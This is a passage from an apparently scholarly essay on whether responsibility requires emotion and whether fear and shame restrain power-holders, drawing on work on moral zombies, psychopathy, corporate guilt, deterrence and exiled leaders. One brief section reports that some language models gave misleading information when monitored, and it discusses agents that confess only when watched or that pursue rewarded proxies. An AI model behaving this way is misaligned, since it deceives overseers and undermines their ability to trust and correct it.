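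Even Carlsson's view does not establish that an agent must be able to feel blame to be held responsible, because someone can deserve what he is unable to receive. Harris may have deserved to feel guilty even if he was incapable of it. A defender of the thesis needs the stronger claim that a being that could never feel guilt cannot deserve to feel it.

Whether the person doing the blaming must feel anything is a separate question from whether the agent being blamed must. Brink and Nelkin (2024) argue that we can blame someone without any emotion, and can judge someone blameworthy without blaming them. An auditor who feels nothing when finding a department at fault may still be blaming it. So anyone who argues that blame requires feeling has to specify whose feeling they mean.

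### Moral zombies

The fullest statement of the understanding claim concerns software. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, adapts a thought experiment from the philosophy of mind, in which a zombie is an exact physical copy of a human being that has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, protect the weak, and insult and betray people just as we do, but it would feel no pain, guilt or remorse. Véliz argues that it could not be a moral agent, and that the algorithms which sort job applicants or assess defendants are like it in this respect. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

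1. Algorithms and moral zombies are not sentient, meaning that they cannot feel pleasure or pain.
2. A being that has never felt pain cannot understand what it means to inflict pain on someone.
3. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons.
4. Autonomy (governing oneself by reasons) and accountability (being answerable to others for what one does) both require this understanding and the ability to act on it.
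5. Algorithms and moral zombies are therefore neither autonomous nor accountable, and so they are not moral agents.

Véliz considers eight looser meanings of autonomy. A tornado moves without human help, for example, so that kind of independence has nothing to do with moral agency. She concedes that she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks they feel something.

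Some of Véliz's evidence is out of date. In 2021 she wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that software which finds poor people for expensive, worthless colleges cannot wonder whether this is right. People now change what language models do by arguing with them, and the models sometimes refuse a task on moral grounds. Véliz could answer that such a refusal is just a product of training, but a person's scruples are also a product of upbringing. She also says that algorithms "could not have acted otherwise, given their design and input". If determinism is true, the same holds for people, and Strawson argued that we do not exempt anyone for this reason. Her argument therefore has to rest on algorithms' lack of feeling.

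The argument that understanding requires feeling looks strongest when "understanding" means knowing what pain is like, since somebody who had never felt anything would by definition lack this knowledge. It is less clear that responsibility requires such knowledge. In an example close to Darwall's, Véliz imagines a moral zombie standing on a woman's foot. Véliz doubts that a zombie which moved when asked would be responding to the woman's reason, since it has never been in pain. On Darwall's account, the zombie would have a reason to move simply because the foot is hers and she has told it to. A surgeon can likewise respect a patient's religious refusal of a blood transfusion without any idea of what sacrilege feels like.

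Véliz allows that people can understand pains they have never had, as when a man sympathises with a woman in labour. She thinks it is enough to have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Nicolas Danziger, Kenneth Prkachin and Jean-Claude Willer studied twelve people born unable to feel physical pain. The patients tended to underrate the pain of injuries described to them, but they judged pain from people's faces about as well as the comparison group did. So people can learn a good deal about a kind of suffering without having experienced it. But these patients knew fear and grief, and could have reasoned from those. No human being has ever lacked all feeling, so evidence about humans cannot show whether a being that did would understand harm.

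Véliz also relies on a claim she takes from Hume, that beliefs alone do not move people to act morally. When we imagine injuring someone, we flinch, and she thinks the flinch is part of how we come to treat the injury as a reason. This is plausible for human beings, but to extend it to all other beings, she has to rule out that one could give weight to others' interests in some other way. She says that an unfeeling AI's values would only be "items on a list", ranked by a number. She also suspects that a programmer could give it nothing better than proxies. A machine told not to make people cry would refuse to vaccinate children, and exceptions added by hand would never cover every case. This is a serious objection to rule-following programs. It has less force against systems that learn from examples, though these can also learn to pursue a proxy if their training happens to reward it.

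Her most practical worry is that designers and owners will escape blame if people direct it at the machine. She is right that they might, but the bad effects of calling something an agent do not show that it isn't one. Blaming the machine also need not reduce the blame on its designers and owners, since two parties can both be fully to blame, as when one person hires another to commit a crime.

The moral zombie creates a difficulty for Véliz. By definition it would explain itself to a court, accept criticism and change its ways exactly as a human being would, so no forum could discover that it was not responsible. She says she is looking for moral agents for a practical purpose, to know whom to hold to account. For that purpose, the zombie would differ from a human being only in that punishment would not hurt it. She calls punishing a robot "mere staging", because prison is a punishment only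 for a being that values its freedom. Here her case no longer depends on what the zombie understands, and comes close to Carlsson's.

### The evidence from psychopathy

Psychopaths are the closest human test case for this question. Psychopathy is a personality disorder marked by callousness, shallow emotion and lack of remorse. Researchers usually measure it with Robert Hare's checklist, which gives a score out of 40. Véliz uses psychopaths to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be a moral agent. She argues that psychopaths are often intelligent and can report what other people think is wrong, but have no moral convictions of their own.

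The psychologist James Blair provided the best-known evidence for this in *A cognitive developmental approach to morality* (1995). He compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders, all patients in secure hospitals. They heard short stories about children who broke moral rules, such as by hitting another child, or conventional ones, such as by talking in class. Blair asked whether each act was permissible, how serious it was and why, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it. Most people, including young children, think that hitting would still be wrong but talking would not.

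Unlike the comparison group, the psychopaths did not distinguish moral rules from conventions. Blair had expected them to treat moral rules as conventions, but they treated conventions as moral rules, condemning talking in class even when the teacher permitted it. He suggested that they wanted to show how well they had learned the rules, perhaps because they hoped to be released. The psychopaths were also less likely than the comparison group to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong.

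If the psychopaths were trying to make a good impression, the test may have measured that instead of their understanding. Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl therefore redesigned it for *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?* (2012). They gave 109 prison inmates a list of acts, told them that other people had judged half of the acts to be wrong even if no rule forbade them, and asked them to identify that half. An inmate who called everything immoral would now get half the answers wrong. An inmate's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but some components of the score did, and so did IQ. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

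Their version also has a weakness, since an inmate could succeed just by knowing what other people condemn, and Véliz already grants that psychopaths can know this. Later reviews nevertheless make a broad moral deficit unlikely. Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld combined the available studies in *Do psychopathic individuals possess a misaligned moral compass?* (2018) and found only weak correlations, between about 0.1 and 0.2, between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement. A systematic review by Larsen, Jalava and Griffiths (2020) found little support for the belief that people who score high on Hare's checklist have no conscience.

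Levy (2014), in *Psychopaths and blame*, argues that psychopaths would not deserve full blame even if they knew right from wrong, because their actions lack the content that full blame requires. Someone with little sense of what it is to have plans and a future may intend to hurt his victim without intending everything that makes hurting a person so serious. *Responsibility status of the psychopath*, by contrast, argues that anyone who can govern himself rationally can also grasp moral considerations. If psychopaths cannot grasp them, we should expect their reasoning to be impaired in other ways too, and the paper's author thinks clinical research shows that it is. In that case, their moral failures are weak evidence about the role of emotion, because their reasoning is impaired as well.

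Psychopaths are not moral zombies, because they feel pleasure, anger and pain, though Véliz cites research linking callousness with a higher tolerance for pain. She claims only that sentience is necessary for moral agency, not sufficient. The example of psychopaths could at most show that a being can feel without being fully responsible, not that a being without feelings could never be responsible.

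Criminal law mostly does not exempt psychopaths from responsibility. Under the M'Naghten rules of 1843, which still govern the insanity defence in England, a defendant must show that a defect of reason kept him from knowing what he was doing or that it was wrong. English courts take "wrong" to mean against the law, and psychopaths generally know what the law forbids. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code does not allow an insanity defence based on an abnormality that shows itself only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct. Partial defences are sometimes available. In *R v Byrne* (1960), the English Court of Criminal Appeal reduced a sexual psychopath's murder conviction to manslaughter because he had great difficulty controlling his impulses, but it left his life sentence in place.

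A diagnosis of psychopathy can lead to a longer sentence. For *The Double-Edged Sword* (2012), Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery gave 181 American judges an invented case of a psychopath convicted of a violent assault. Judges who read expert evidence about the biological causes of the disorder imposed an average of 12.8 years, and the others imposed 13.9. Both averages were well above the roughly nine years that the judges usually gave for the crime. The law therefore holds people responsible whether or not they can feel guilt. But courts have never had to deal with a defendant who could feel nothing, and even a psychopath can dislike being in prison.

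### States that do the work of guilt

Perhaps guilt matters only because of what it makes people do. Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, defend this view for companies, universities, armies and other organisations. They assume for the sake of argument that responsibility requires a capacity for guilt and indignation, then ask which features of these emotions are necessary.

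A guilty person believes that she did something bad through ill will or lack of regard, and she keeps returning to that thought. She is sorry, ready to accept treatment she would otherwise resent, and inclined to compensate her victims and change her ways. She does these things at least partly because she was at fault, not merely to improve her position. Björnsson and Hess take this last condition seriously and quote the philosopher Paul Russell, who compares people without moral feelings to people without fear, who may know that something is dangerous but do not respond as others would. Moral feelings make certain facts stand out and supply a motive that does not depend on outside sanctions.

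Björnsson and Hess give the example of Acme, an imaginary chemicals company. A competitor accuses Acme of polluting a river, and a preliminary investigation suggests it is true. The board votes to adopt the position that Acme is responsible. The company then reprimands the managers in charge, hires a consultant to find out what went wrong, gives money to environmental causes and begins a long cleanup. All this could happen even if every employee privately thought the accusation false, because the staff act on the company's commitments, just as they might carry out a business plan they dislike. When a fuller investigation shows that the competitor itself polluted the river, Acme withdraws its apologies and attacks the competitor. Björnsson and Hess conclude that Acme has had the moral equivalents of guilt and indignation.

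Acme may compensate people it has harmed because it has a standing policy of doing so, even at a loss, and not because it has calculated the effect on its publicity. It may have first adopted the policy to protect its image, but evolution may have given humans guilt for equally self-serving reasons, and we do not think remorse is insincere because of that. The company can also hire people who are good at noticing moral problems and give them the authority to direct its attention to those problems, somewhat as feelings direct a person's attention.

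LeBar (2019) stresses that this argument has a lot to prove, since the guilt must belong to the organisation itself and not to the people in it. Björnsson and Hess meet part of this demand by imagining employees who feel nothing about the river, but they concede in a footnote that a company's guilt will normally go deeper if its members share it. Without that support, the guilt depends on policies that a board can repeal in an afternoon, whereas few people can simply decide to stop feeling guilty.

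The harder objection is that guilt hurts, and indignant people want it to. If someone admitted a serious wrong, paid compensation and reformed, all with perfect calm, his victims would feel that he had not really taken it in. Björnsson and Hess deny that responsibility requires pain. They say people want a wrongdoer to feel pain because it is disruptive and he wants to avoid it. An organisation that sets out to change its values comes into conflict with its own habits and earlier commitments, and it is motivated to avoid such conflict. They think this unwelcome disruption can satisfy indignation as well as pain can.

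Carlsson thinks it cannot, because a wrongdoer deserves to suffer, and suffering is bad for the one who undergoes it. The reorganisation at Acme will certainly be bad for somebody, most likely employees who have to work late and may have had nothing to do with the river. For it to be bad for Acme as well, Acme itself would have to be capable of suffering, apart from the people who work there. Björnsson and Hess deliberately leave aside whether organisations have experiences, so their account cannot establish this. Shoemaker (2019) takes an intermediate position, that a corporation can be blameworthy without being a fit target for blame.

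How much this objection matters depends on what blame is for. If its purpose is to get a wrongdoer to acknowledge a wrong, make up for it and change, Acme can do all of that, whether or not a fine would have worked better. If victims are also entitled to see the wrongdoer suffer, Acme can never give them everything they are entitled to. Many philosophers doubt that anyone deserves to suffer, even the worst human offenders, and for them Acme's inability to suffer does not reduce its responsibility. For those who believe wrongdoers do deserve to suffer, that inability is a real loss, but it limits retribution, not the company's understanding of what it did.

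### Whether agency is enough

Recent work on AI often drops the requirement of emotion. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025; working paper, updated July 2026) describes agency as a matter of degree. An agent represents its surroundings, has goals, forms expectations, chooses, plans and learns from its mistakes, all more or less independently. A sponge larva looking for a place on a reef has a little agency, and humans have a great deal. Chai and Railton see little reason to think that current AI agents have experiences, but they don't think we have to settle that question before applying norms to them. They argue that we already apply rules against harm, deception and broken agreements to companies and public institutions without supposing that these have moral emotions. In their view, it is enough that an agent can pursue goals, cooperate, follow or violate norms, and respond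 to incentives.

This shows that norms can govern an unfeeling agent, but not that the agent would be to blame for breaking them. Susienka's complaint that software cannot bear the moral weight of a decision would also still apply, since it concerns what decision-makers owe the people they decide about.

Chai and Railton also ask why an AI agent would care about such norms, and answer much as the social contract theorists do. Most agents need security, resources and other agents' cooperation, so they gain from mutual restraint, and a single dominant AI would threaten the others as much as it threatened us. As with Gauthier's bargainers, this motive weakens in any agent strong enough to do without the rest. AI agents also lack the sociable dispositions that evolution gave humans, and Chai and Railton call the creation of many capable agents without those dispositions "a problem of unknown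 dimensions". They note that some language models have already produced misleading information in response to attempts to monitor them.

That behaviour also matters for the functional account of guilt. An agent that admits its faults only when it thinks someone is watching does not have the equivalent of guilt, because its response is purely strategic. Björnsson and Hess's standard is therefore demanding even though it does not require feeling, and a machine could fail it for the same reasons a hypocrite would. Finding states in a language model that influence its behaviour much as emotions influence ours would not show that the model meets the standard, unless those states also led it to make amends when it had nothing to gain.

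Both papers suggest that others can help to bring about moral agency. Chai and Railton compare training AI agents to raising children, who learn through practice to judge situations for themselves. Björnsson and Hess think it can be worth directing indignation at a company that has no equivalent of a conscience, since public pressure may lead it to create one. Strawson said parents do something similar when they treat a small child as partly responsible, at first as a rehearsal and gradually in earnest. But the child normally learns to feel guilty in the process, whereas a company can learn to make amends without anyone feeling guilty. With an AI agent, it may be hard to tell from outside whether it has learned even to make amends or only when to apologise.

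## Do fear, loss and shame restrain people who hold power?

The deterrence claim is that nobody can restrain a power-holder who cannot suffer a loss. This is a claim about behaviour, so evidence bears on it more directly than on the question of who deserves blame. All of the evidence comes from humans, so it can show how far the prospect of suffering restrains people, and whether the prospect of worse suffering restrains them more, but not how a being without feelings would act. Most of it concerns ordinary offenders. The scarcer research on rulers suggests that frightened rulers are sometimes more dangerous than safe ones.

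### How much does a punishment have to hurt?

Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham, who founded the theory of deterrence in the eighteenth century, distinguished three properties of a punishment. Certainty is the probability that an offender is punished, severity is how bad the punishment is, and celerity is how soon it follows the offence. In the simplest version of the theory, people weigh what they would gain from an offence against the probability of punishment multiplied by its severity. A one-in-ten chance of ten years in prison should then deter as much as a one-in-five chance of five years. If that were right, a state that caught few offenders could compensate by punishing them more harshly.

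In practice this works badly. The criminologist Daniel Nagin, who has reviewed the research several times, concluded in *Deterrence* (2013) that a stronger police presence consistently deters crime, but that lengthening already long sentences has a modest effect at most. He judged that studies of the death penalty provide no useful information about whether it deters crime. Tyler (2024) similarly ranks the certainty of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last.

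In a later chapter, also called *Deterrence*, Nagin singles out five studies of imprisonment as especially convincing. Three found no effect from a harsher threat. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors began taking gun offenders with criminal records to federal court, where sentences were far longer, but this had no apparent effect on homicides. In Florida, offending did not drop detectably at 18, when offenders come under the adult courts. In a national survey, young men's estimates of their chance of going to jail for stealing a car rose by 5.2 percentage points when they reached the age of criminal majority, but the researcher found no convincing change in their behavior.

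Californians with two convictions for serious crimes, who faced 25 years or more for a third, were somewhat deterred. Their arrest rate was about 20 percent lower than that of similar people whose second trial had ended in conviction for a lesser offence. The fifth study, a randomised trial, tested ways to make people pay overdue fines. The imminent threat of jail worked very well, even though the stay would have been short, and the researchers called this "the miracle of the cells".

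Nagin infers that crime falls steeply as sentences rise from nothing, but that making long sentences longer, for example by adding a twentieth year, deters almost nobody. This is a problem for the view that power-holders are kept in check by how much they could suffer. If that view were right, the people who could suffer most should behave best, and the most terrible threats should work best.

The evidence supports a weaker form of the deterrence claim. People paid their fines because they minded the thought of jail, and Nagin stresses that even a consequence that is certain deters only if it is distasteful. *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of his work, describes the certainty of being caught as a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment. But none of these studies involved people who did not mind the punishment at all, so they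 don't show that certainty alone would deter such people. The difference between minding a little and not minding at all could matter more than any other, if deterrence rises most steeply there.

Nagin's explanation for why the certainty of being caught deters crime also allows vulnerability to play a part. People can lose their jobs, their standing and the good opinion of their families through arrest alone, whatever a court later decides. Criminologists call the deterrent effect of these informal losses "fear of arrest". If it is as large as Nagin suspects, much of the apparent fear of punishment is fear of disgrace. Officials and executives usually have more standing to lose than burglars do.

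People who hold power are also harder to catch. In September 1944 the German occupiers of Denmark arrested the entire Danish police force. Robberies and other street crimes rose sharply, but fraud changed much less. Perhaps something other than the police was restraining fraudsters, or perhaps the police had never restrained them much. Bribery is more like fraud than robbery, because both parties hide it, so we can't assume that the evidence about police patrols applies to corrupt ministers.

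Threatening people with a loss can change what they do, but punishing them often does not seem to teach restraint. Nagin and two colleagues compared imprisonment with penalties served outside prison and concluded that prison either makes no difference to later offending or slightly increases it.

### Rulers who cannot afford to lose

Police seldom arrest a sitting head of state. Rulers have more to fear from their successors, and the danger depends on how they leave office. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) found that about 8 percent of leaders who left in a regular way, for example after an election, ended up in exile, in jail or dead, compared with 80 percent of those who left in an irregular way, typically through a coup. People who seize power have good reason to stop their predecessor from taking it back.

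Goemans (2000), in *Fighting for Survival*, argued that the prospect of exile, prison or death can prolong wars. The risk is greatest for leaders of mixed regimes, in which several groups compete for power but much of the population has no part in it. These leaders are likely to lose office and face one of these punishments whether they lose a war moderately or disastrously. Leaders of democracies and dictatorships are less likely to suffer both after a moderate defeat, so they have more reason to settle.

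Suppose a leader who fights on will either win, which he values at 1, or face prison or death, which he values at 0. If he could instead negotiate a defeat and retire quietly, and valued that at 0.4, fighting on would be better for him only if his chance of winning was above 40 percent. If a negotiated defeat also led to prison, he would have reason to fight on with any chance of winning. Political scientists call this gambling for resurrection. The leader risks very little by fighting on, because he would lose everything if he stopped, but soldiers on both sides die while the war continues.

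Goemans found that wars involving a losing mixed regime last longer than others and kill more people on both sides. He develops the theory further in his book *War and Punishment*, using it to explain why German and Russian leaders continued the First World War after they realised they were losing. The comparison between regime types is suggestive, but it does not measure anyone's fear. Mixed regimes might also fight on because their competing factions cannot agree on terms.

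Fear can start wars too. By 1978 Idi Amin, the dictator of Uganda, was losing control of his army. Two regiments mutinied after his vice-president was hurt in a suspicious car accident. Amin's forces crushed the mutiny, and he started a war by sending troops after survivors who had fled into Tanzania. Tanzanian soldiers later found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in the bush and concluded that Amin's side had executed them as mutineers and passed them off as battle deaths. In *Which Way Out?*, Goemans reports that international conflict hardly changes a leader's risk of losing office by regular means but significantly affects the risk of irregular removal. Only leaders who fear a coup would then have much to gain from a war that distracts or disperses their rivals. Hobbes named this kind of distrust as a cause of quarrel among people with no ruler, but a ruler can feel it just as strongly.

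Amin lost the war and ended up in a villa in Saudi Arabia. For a long time, almost any deposed leader, however brutal, could find such an exile. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Krcmaric, 2018) examines whether the prospect of an international trial changed this. Krcmaric compares leaders who had presided over mass atrocities, whom he calls culpable, with leaders who had not, before and after 1998. That year, governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court, and British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, the former dictator of Chile. No foreign state had previously arrested a former leader for international human rights crimes.

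Before 1998 culpable leaders went into exile at almost exactly the same rate as other leaders, but since then they have been about six times less likely to do so. In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, a summary of the article, Krcmaric (2018) contrasts Idi Amin of Uganda and Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines, who both retired abroad, with Muammar Gaddafi of Libya and Laurent Gbagbo of the Ivory Coast, who held on to power until their enemies killed or captured them.

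Krcmaric's doctoral dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma* (2015), reports two further changes. Since 1998, civil conflicts have lasted significantly longer when a culpable leader was in power, which was not the case before. Leaders have also become about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities. Krcmaric thinks the same threat explains both changes. It gives leaders who have not committed atrocities a reason to avoid them, since they may need a safe exile one day, but it gives leaders who have already committed them a reason to stay and fight.

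The finding about exile is better supported than the one about atrocities. Culpable leaders and other leaders experienced the same changes after 1998, so a general decline in the appeal of exile would not explain why a gap opened between them. The finding about atrocities rests on a comparison of two periods that differed in many ways, partly because the Cold War ended a few years before the dividing line, so fear of prosecution may explain only part of the fall.

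A leader with a powerful ally can still find safe exile and escape a court that most leaders would have to worry about. In 2018 Krcmaric also named Bashar al-Assad of Syria as a leader who preferred to fight on, and Assad did so for years. After losing power he fled to Moscow, where he is reportedly enjoying fine dining and video games, according to Good Authority's *Is exile a dead end or a launching pad for opposition?*.

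Other scholars describe the same trap in cases without an international court. In a dissertation on civil wars, Prorok argues that leaders whom both their own side and their opponents blame for a war will prolong it when it goes badly, because they expect to be punished if they give up. Amnesties were once a common way out, but Kim (2024) notes that international law increasingly restricts them, even where a settlement may depend on one. Promising safety to a culpable leader may end a war sooner, but it may also weaken the threat of punishment for the next leader who considers a massacre. The evidence does not establish which effect generally matters more, but it does show that making leaders more afraid does not always lead to better outcomes.

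### What shame tells people

Someone else has to carry out threats of prison and death, whereas shame seems to offer a restraint that power-holders carry with them. Psychologists often distinguish shame, the thought that "I am a bad person", from guilt, the thought that "I did something bad". *When style meets strategy* (2026) notes that more recent work treats the two as overlapping, with effects that depend on how people interpret their situation.

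The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known defence of shame in *Shame and Necessity* (1993), a study of ancient Greek ethics. Modern moralists tend to prefer guilt because it directs attention to the victim, whereas shame can look like worry about appearances. Williams agreed that guilt directs attention to victims, but thought that shame, unlike guilt, shows people how an act fits with who they are and who they hope to be. An official who feels guilty about stopping a family's money without checking knows that she has wronged them and owes them something. If she is ashamed, she also sees that she has become the kind of person who would do that, and that this is what she would have to change.

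Williams argued that people feel shame before an "internalised other", an imagined observer whose judgement they respect and who need not resemble anyone around them. He was replying to critics who say that a person moved by shame lets her neighbours decide what is right. He also thought that this observer keeps people in touch with reality. Glaucon had asked whether a just man would stay just if everyone believed him wicked. Williams pointed out that a man whose convictions nobody shared would have trouble knowing whether he was the only just person in the city or a deluded crank.

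If Williams is right, shame is a source of ethical knowledge, and a ruler who could not feel it would lack some of that knowledge as well as a motive. That gives some support to the understanding claim. But the knowledge is only as good as the standards of the observer the ruler imagines. One of Williams's main examples is Sophocles's Ajax, a warrior who sets out to murder the Greek commanders for slighting him. The goddess Athena drives him mad, and he slaughters a herd of animals instead. When he recovers, he is so ashamed that he kills himself. He can't bear having made himself ridiculous, and he can't face his father, a hero who would despise him for it, but he is not ashamed of having planned to murder his comrades. Ajax correctly sees that he has failed by his own standards, but his shame doesn't help him judge whether those standards are good.

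In *Shame closely tracks the threat of devaluation by others, even across cultures*, Sznycer, Tooby and colleagues (2016) start from the theory that shame evolved to protect people from losing value in the eyes of others, since our ancestors depended on others for food and protection. If so, people should feel more ashamed of things that others would judge more harshly. The researchers wrote 29 short scenarios, such as neglecting one's children or having poor table manners. One group of participants rated how negatively they would view someone else in each situation, and another group rated how ashamed they would feel in that situation themselves.

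The two sets of ratings matched closely, with correlations of 0.69 in the United States, 0.79 in India and 0.67 in Israel (a perfect match would be 1). Sadness and anxiety did not follow the ratings in the same way. *Cross-cultural invariances in the architecture of shame* later extended the work to 899 people in 15 small communities around the world and found an average correlation of 0.84.

These results show that people anticipate disapproval accurately, which they must do for shame to restrain them. They do not show that shame does restrain people, because the participants only imagined what they would feel. It is also uncertain whether the feeling itself matters. Sznycer and colleagues use "emotion" to mean a program in the brain that coordinates thought, motivation and behaviour, rather than just a feeling. They leave open whether such a program could work without anything being felt.

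The researchers also compared scenarios on which Indians and Americans disagree, and there shame followed local opinion rather than the views of the other country. A minister whose colleagues admire toughness may therefore be ashamed of showing mercy, and someone who tortures prisoners may be ashamed only of doing it badly. Shame can restrain such people from harming others only if they care what their victims, or someone who sides with the victims, would think.

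According to *The evolution of shame and its display*, people also adjust the shame they anticipate to the chance that others will find out. On that theory, a ring like Gyges's would weaken shame as well as the fear of prison. On Williams's account, by contrast, the internalised other can make people feel shame even when no one else will find out. The difference matters a great deal for people who can hide their conduct by classifying documents and dismissing witnesses. The experiments of Sznycer and colleagues did not vary the chance of discovery, so they can't settle which account is right, and each could be true of different people.

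It would also matter if power itself made people less aware of others, as many popular books claim. In a famous experiment in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues led some participants to think of themselves as powerful, then asked them to draw a capital E on their foreheads. These participants were more likely than others to draw it so that it read correctly from their own side and backwards to anyone facing them. Other experiments in the paper seemed to show that powerful people forget that others lack their private information.

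Most attempts to repeat this work have not reproduced its results. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists one replication of *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, by the large project Many Labs 3, and records it as a failure. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the forehead test in person and online and found a combined odds ratio of 0.85 (95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.33). An odds ratio of 1 would mean no effect, so the result is compatible with no effect or with an effect in either direction. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017), including Galinsky, replied in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* that such effects depend on how easily participants remember having had power.

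A related study of empathic concern also failed to replicate. FORRT's *Narrowing down to open up for other people's concerns* reports a 2025 replication with 265 people that found no significant difference between participants in the powerful and powerless conditions. These experiments are poor evidence that long-serving rulers lose touch with the people they rule, though such rulers may well do so. Even a reliable result would reveal little about the effect of thirty years in power, because the participants only thought about having power.

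### How shame turns against others

Sznycer and colleagues acknowledge that shame can stop people from doing something disgraceful but can also lead them to hide it, and that people who have lost others' goodwill sometimes turn to aggression, using threats to get what that goodwill once brought them. Whether shame restrains someone depends more on which of these responses it produces than on how strong it is.

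For *Two Faces of Shame* (2014), June Tangney, Jeffrey Stuewig and Andres Martinez assessed 476 inmates soon after they arrived at an American jail, recording how prone each was to guilt, to shame and to blaming other people. They interviewed 332 of them a year after release and obtained arrest records for 446. Inmates who were prone to guilt were less likely to reoffend. Proneness to shame did not directly predict reoffending, because it seemed to have two opposite effects. Shame-prone inmates who blamed others were more likely to return to crime, while those who did not were less likely to.

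The researchers' explanation is that guilt and shame make people want to do different things. People who feel guilty can confess, apologise or repair the damage, and feel better for it. People who feel ashamed see a defect in themselves, which is harder to repair than an act, and one way to escape the pain is to blame somebody else. This defensive response can end in aggression, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *After Committing a Crime, Guilt and Shame Predict Re-Offense*.

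The researchers measured the inmates' emotions before the later offences, which makes the study more informative than a survey taken at one time. But they did not assign anyone to feel guilt, and people prone to it may differ in other ways that also reduce crime. Philosophers have questioned the conclusions Tangney draws from this kind of research. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* points to a tension in her work with Stuewig. They regard shame as mostly counterproductive, yet they hold that psychopaths are the only people without any capacity for it, and they concede that among offenders some shame is better than none. The critic asks why shame would be a sign of moral sensibility in criminals but not in everyone else.

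Jail inmates have little power over others, so any lesson for officials is partly guesswork. But a senior official has far better means of blaming someone else than an inmate does. She can commission an inquiry into her subordinates, brief reporters against them and dismiss the one who complained. If shame becomes dangerous instead of restraining when people blame others, then power makes it easier for them to respond in that dangerous way.

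The Australian criminologist John Braithwaite thought that the effect of shaming depends largely on how people express their disapproval. In *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989), he distinguished reintegrative from stigmatising shaming. In reintegrative shaming, people condemn the act but still treat the offender as someone worth keeping, and they end by showing forgiveness or acceptance. In stigmatising shaming, they treat the offender as a bad person, and the shaming does not end. Braithwaite argued that the first kind reduces crime and the second drives offenders towards groups that admire what others condemn. He also applied the distinction to companies, which raises the separate problem of who would feel the shame.

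Reintegrative shaming might occur when offenders meet their victims. *The Psychological Impact of Participation in Victim-Offender Mediation on Offenders* found that offenders who took part in mediation accepted more responsibility afterwards and reported more guilt, shame and empathy for the victim. This suggests that people can feel more shame without becoming more defensive, although feeling more remorse may not lead them to commit fewer crimes.

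Disgraced rulers are hard to reintegrate. Braithwaite's offender returns to a family, a school or a job, where others can watch him. A minister who returns to her old post regains her power, and her victims may reasonably object. Permanently excluding her from office is safer for them, but it gives her little reason to admit anything beforehand. She could instead regain her standing as a citizen but not her office, though this would take more self-control from an angry public than Braithwaite's theory requires of a classroom. A ruler rejected by the rest of the world may also find, in his own army or party, the admiring group that Braithwaite feared.

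Martha Nussbaum is more suspicious of shame than Braithwaite. In *Hiding from Humanity* (2004), she traces it to infancy, when babies want complete control over the people who feed and comfort them but discover that they are helpless. She calls the resulting pain "primitive shame", shame at being needy and imperfect at all. Most people learn to live with their weakness, but those who do not may try to get rid of the feeling by calling themselves normal and shaming people with disabilities, minorities or the poor.

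Nussbaum draws on Klaus Theweleit's study of German officers who joined right-wing militias after the First World War. In their writings, these men longed to be hard and metallic and loathed anything soft, especially women. They had just lost a war and were vulnerable, but they were unwilling to accept their vulnerability. On Nussbaum's account, making such men feel more exposed would make them more brutal, because their brutality was already a defence against that feeling.

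Nussbaum therefore opposed punishments that work by humiliation, such as making offenders carry signs that announce their crimes, because they insult the offender's dignity and invite a crowd to enjoy feeling superior. She preferred guilt, which concerns a particular act and allows for repair. But she did not reject all shame. She thought prosperous Americans might be right to feel ashamed of how much their comfort depends on badly paid work, if nobody forces the shame on them. This is shame at failing to live up to a decent ideal, and it resembles what Williams had in mind.

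Nussbaum's theory of infancy is speculative, but a reader can doubt it and still accept the rest of her argument. The inmates Tangney studied who blamed others behaved much as Nussbaum would expect, regardless of what happened to them in infancy. Nussbaum also disagrees with Williams less than it seems, because he described what shame can teach people who can bear it, while she described what people do when they can't. Neither gives a way to tell, before someone takes office, whether that person can bear shame.

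### Whose fear matters

Judith Shklar's essay *The Liberalism of Fear* (1989) is about the fear felt by people subject to power. Shklar, who had fled Europe as a child to escape the Nazis, thought the worst evil in politics was cruelty, in which the strong deliberately inflict pain on the weak, together with the fear it creates. She thought a liberal state's first task was to free people from that fear, and that the state itself, with its police, soldiers and prisons, was the most likely source of it.

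Shklar assumed that some officials will behave lawlessly and brutally unless something prevents them. She relied on the rule of law, divided powers and citizens able to protect themselves, rather than on rulers' good character. Some of these arrangements do frighten officials, and she accepted that any system of law involves a minimum of fear. But she treated officials' fear only as a means of protecting the ruled. If the ruled are safe from arbitrary arrest, it does not matter on her view whether the police chief is afraid. A police chief who is so afraid that he arrests people to protect himself makes things worse, because the ruled are less safe.

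Defenders of the deterrence claim can argue that somebody has to enforce divided powers, and that judges and legislators do so by threatening officials with losses. This is largely true of human governments, but research on criminal sentences suggests that the losses can be small. Ministers in a working democracy mostly risk their office and reputation, and former leaders who left office by regular means seldom suffer anything worse. A minister can survive these losses, so she has little reason to start a war to avoid them. They restrain her when discovery is likely, when she can avoid them by behaving well, and when she cares about the opinion of someone who objects to abuse.

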